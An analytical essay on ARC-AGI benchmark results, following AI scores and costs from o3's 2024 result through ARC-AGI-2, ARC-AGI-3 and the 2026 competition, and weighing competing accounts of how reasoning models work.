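The scores of 0% for GPT-3 and 5% for GPT-4o are accurate, but they cover one family of models, used in the simplest way. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) shows that other models already scored higher than GPT-4o in September 2024, and that systems built for the puzzles scored higher still.

| System | Hidden set | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Semi-private | 5% |
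| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Semi-private | 14% |
| o1-preview | Semi-private | 18% |
| Full o1, depending on setting | Semi-private | 25–32% |
| GPT-4o writing programs (Greenblatt) | Semi-private | 43% |
| Berman's purpose-built system | Semi-private | 53.6% |
| Best single competition entry | Private | 55.5% |
| Large ensemble of competition entries | Private | 81% |
| o3-preview, low compute | Semi-private | 75.7% |
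| o3-preview, high compute | Semi-private | 87.5% |

(The livestream chart showed 13% for o1-preview, not 18%.)

GPT-4o was a low starting point, since Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also not a reasoning model, had scored nearly three times as high. Progress had also sped up well before o3. Two weeks before the livestream, ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best competition score had risen from 33% to 55.5% during 2024.

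o3's jump was real, but smaller than the 70 points that a viewer of the livestream would have calculated. The fairest comparison for a general model is with the full o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December. At low compute, o3 scored about 44 points above o1's best score. Extra samples and practice on ARC tasks may explain some of that gain, but the released o3 still beat o1 by 21 points. In April 2025 ARC Prize wrote that models relying on a single chain of thought tended to stall at around 30%, and that the released o3 had passed that level.

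o3's lead over purpose-built systems was smaller, about 22 points over Berman's. The 81% ensemble is harder to compare with o3 because it was tested on different puzzles and ARC Prize didn't explain how it combined the entries' answers. If ARC Prize counted a puzzle as solved whenever any entry got it right, the 81% would overstate what a working system could do. Still, the score suggests that ARC-AGI-1 was nearly exhausted as a test even without o3, and Chollet wrote in the same report that the benchmark was "saturating".

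A score in the lower half of the scale, such as 32%, is also weak evidence of whether a system can reason. ARC Prize had noted in September that a brute-force search with no AI in it could solve at least half of the puzzles. A general model's score of 75.7% is harder to dismiss.

### Two accounts of how o3 worked

Chollet thought of an ordinary language model as a library of small programs learned from human writing. A prompt retrieves one of these programs and the model applies it. That works on familiar tasks, but a new task requires combining several of them into a program the model doesn't already have. Chollet believed GPT models could not do this, however large they grew.

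He thought o3 could, because its chain of thought was such a program, written in ordinary language as a list of steps for turning one grid into another. He compared o3's supposed search through these chains to the way AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches through possible moves.

Chollet saw two weaknesses in such a system. A solver that writes computer code can test it on the example grids, but a list of steps in English needs another model to evaluate it, and that model may judge badly on unfamiliar material. He also thought that o3 depended on chains of thought produced by people and labelled by experts, whereas AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.

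Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a simpler account. He described o1 as a language model trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. He said o3 came from doing more of this training. Lambert also thought o1 and o3 could each be a single language model. He called the talk of tree search misguided in a passage that Mitchell quoted in her aiguide post. Mitchell did not know which account was right.

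McAleese's account is more likely. He worked at OpenAI, and the token counts fit separate attempts without search. In its own September post, ARC Prize also described OpenAI generating large numbers of artificial chains of thought to train o1, which doesn't fit well with the idea that the system relied on human ones. By April 2025 ARC Prize was more cautious, and called its explanations for the released o3's strong performance speculative.

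If McAleese was right that o3 was a much better-trained o1 and not a new kind of system, ARC Prize's change of mind is awkward. In September 2024, when o1-preview scored 18%, ARC Prize judged that o1 had moved from memorizing answers to memorizing reasoning, but would still struggle with problems that needed new reasoning on the spot. In December, Chollet credited the whole "o series" with fixing that limitation.

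It also weakens Chollet's statement that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", since the main change may have been in training. He added that nobody could have got these results by giving GPT-4 more compute. Greenblatt's program-writing method had got part of the way, raising GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%, but it was too expensive to take much further. Four years of building bigger GPT models had added only five points, so Chollet was right that something besides size had to change.

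### Could o3 adapt to new tasks?

Each hidden puzzle had a rule that o3 had not seen, so in that sense o3 adapted to new tasks. Mitchell questioned whether it did so by using the concepts that the puzzles were meant to test. She gave the example of a DeepMind program that learned to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. When researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels, the program could no longer play well. It had learned which pixels went with which actions, and apparently had no concept of a paddle.

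Mitchell had first complained on Bluesky that solving the puzzles with "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. She later withdrew the term in her post, because a trained model generates o3's attempts intelligently. She wanted to test whether o3 could handle variations on a puzzle, or the same concept in another setting.

In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues ran a related test on ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles that Mitchell's group built around basic concepts. They asked the released o3 and several other models for both the answer grid and the rule in words, then judged whether each rule captured the concept the puzzle's designer intended. On text versions of the puzzles, the best models got about as many grids right as people did, but their rules relied on superficial patterns more often than people's did. On image versions, the models got far fewer grids right,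 but they often described the intended rule and failed to apply it.

This is a good reason not to treat a correct grid as proof of understanding. It doesn't show that o3-preview took the same shortcuts, since that was a different model, and a model's stated rule may not be the one it used. The model also had to work out any shortcut that gives the right answer on a new grid.

The results on ARC-AGI-2 are stronger evidence against a broad new ability. ARC Prize announced this successor to ARC-AGI-1 on 24 March 2025. It looks much like the first test, with coloured grids, but has puzzles that combine several rules or use shapes as symbols. The released o3, which had just reached 53% on ARC-AGI-1, scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort and 2.9% at medium. At high effort it answered only 15 of the 120 puzzles and got about one right.

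Knoop later described the ability more narrowly in ARC Prize (2025), his review of that year's competition. He wrote that reasoning models had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems they had not learned to solve. But he said they could reliably handle a field only if they had enough knowledge of it and answers could be checked, whereas human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. He still considered the arrival of reasoning models as important as the invention of language models. His description fits o3's record better than Chollet's, since o3 had been trained on 300 ARC puzzles and did well on similar ones.

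### What happened to scores and costs

Chollet also predicted that ARC-AGI-2 might bring o3's score below 30% even at high compute, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. The released o3 scored under 3%, which is consistent with the first prediction, although it was not the model he had in mind. The second is harder to check, because the estimate of 53% or less is for the average person tested.

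AI models took a little over a year to catch up. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, and a system the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 54% at about $30. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's results table. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries in that table share a score of 98.5%. This looks like a ceiling, and one or two odd puzzles might explain it. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a comparatively small model, matched o3's 87.5% in August.

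Some of this progress may come from familiarity with ARC puzzles. Knoop believed that models were overfitting to both tests, either incidentally or intentionally, because the public and hidden puzzles are so alike. While solving a puzzle, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colours for the digits 3 (green) and 6 (magenta), although ARC Prize's prompt had not mentioned colours or ARC. Knoop did not know how much this familiarity raised scores.

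Chollet also expected costs to fall quickly and AI to become competitive with people, whom ARC Prize had paid about $5 per puzzle. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per puzzle. ARC Prize advertised this as a gain in efficiency of about 390 times in a year. That number comes from dividing $4,560, its estimate for o3 at high compute, by $11.64. It had adopted the price behind the $4,560 that same month, and its two earlier prices give quite different answers:

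| Price assumed for o3-preview | Gain over high compute (87.5%) | Gain over low compute (75.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 294 times | 1.7 times |
| o1-pro | 2,938 times | 17 times |
| o3-pro | 392 times | 2.3 times |

The choice of run affects the comparison even more than the choice of price, because o3's high-compute run was so expensive that almost any other result looks cheap beside it. GPT-5.2 Pro cost less than half as much as o3's low-compute run at o3-pro's price, and scored about 15 points higher. Chollet was right that costs would fall a lot, but a year later the best score still cost more than twice what ARC Prize had paid a person.

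### Easy for people, hard for AI

Chollet wrote in his report that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He expected people to be able to keep creating such tasks for some time, and ARC-AGI-3 at first supported this. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) replaced the grid puzzles with a set of turn-based games. Kamradt, Knoop and Chollet were on the team. The player gets no instructions and has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a person, so inefficient play earns less. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, and every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported.

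In July, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 7.8%. OpenAI investigated why in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI instead kept the reasoning and had the model summarize long histories. On the public games, this raised the score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text the model wrote to about a sixth. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48%.

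Kamradt published results for both kinds of setup in September, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, which let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a "provider adapter", which preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories, it scored 99.9% for less money. Kamradt wrote that Astra had beaten the human baseline, using fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. He was struck by its ability to turn an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted him calling the model a meaningful step change.

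As with o3, the most widely spread comparison made the jump look bigger than it was. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. But on the standard setup alone, OpenAI's best score had risen by 55 points in eight weeks, more than o3's lead over o1 at low compute.

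GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard score, 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The standard setup is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but the adapter scores are more relevant to Chollet's test, because people playing the games remember what they were thinking a move ago. OpenAI also uses the same memory settings in its ordinary products.

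Smaller systems have also caught up on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2024, ARC Prize promised to keep running its grand prize until an efficient open-source program scored 85%. On 4 December 2026, it announced that four teams had passed that mark on ARC-AGI-2's private set, all running offline. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. The previous year's winning score was 24%. On ARC-AGI-3, the best competition entry scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

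Chollet had written in 2024 that further progress would depend on new ideas. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described a system that reached 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. Several AI agents write and test programs for each puzzle, and another agent revises their answers. Frieder credited the result to many complementary design and training choices, none of them decisive alone. Knoop had expected something like this a year earlier, writing that engineering had become the main obstacle to high accuracy on these puzzles, while efficiency still needed new ideas.

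ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reported that it will test for invention, with tasks that require new ideas. Ordinary people may not find such tasks easy, in which case a low AI score would no longer show the kind of gap that Chollet described in 2024.
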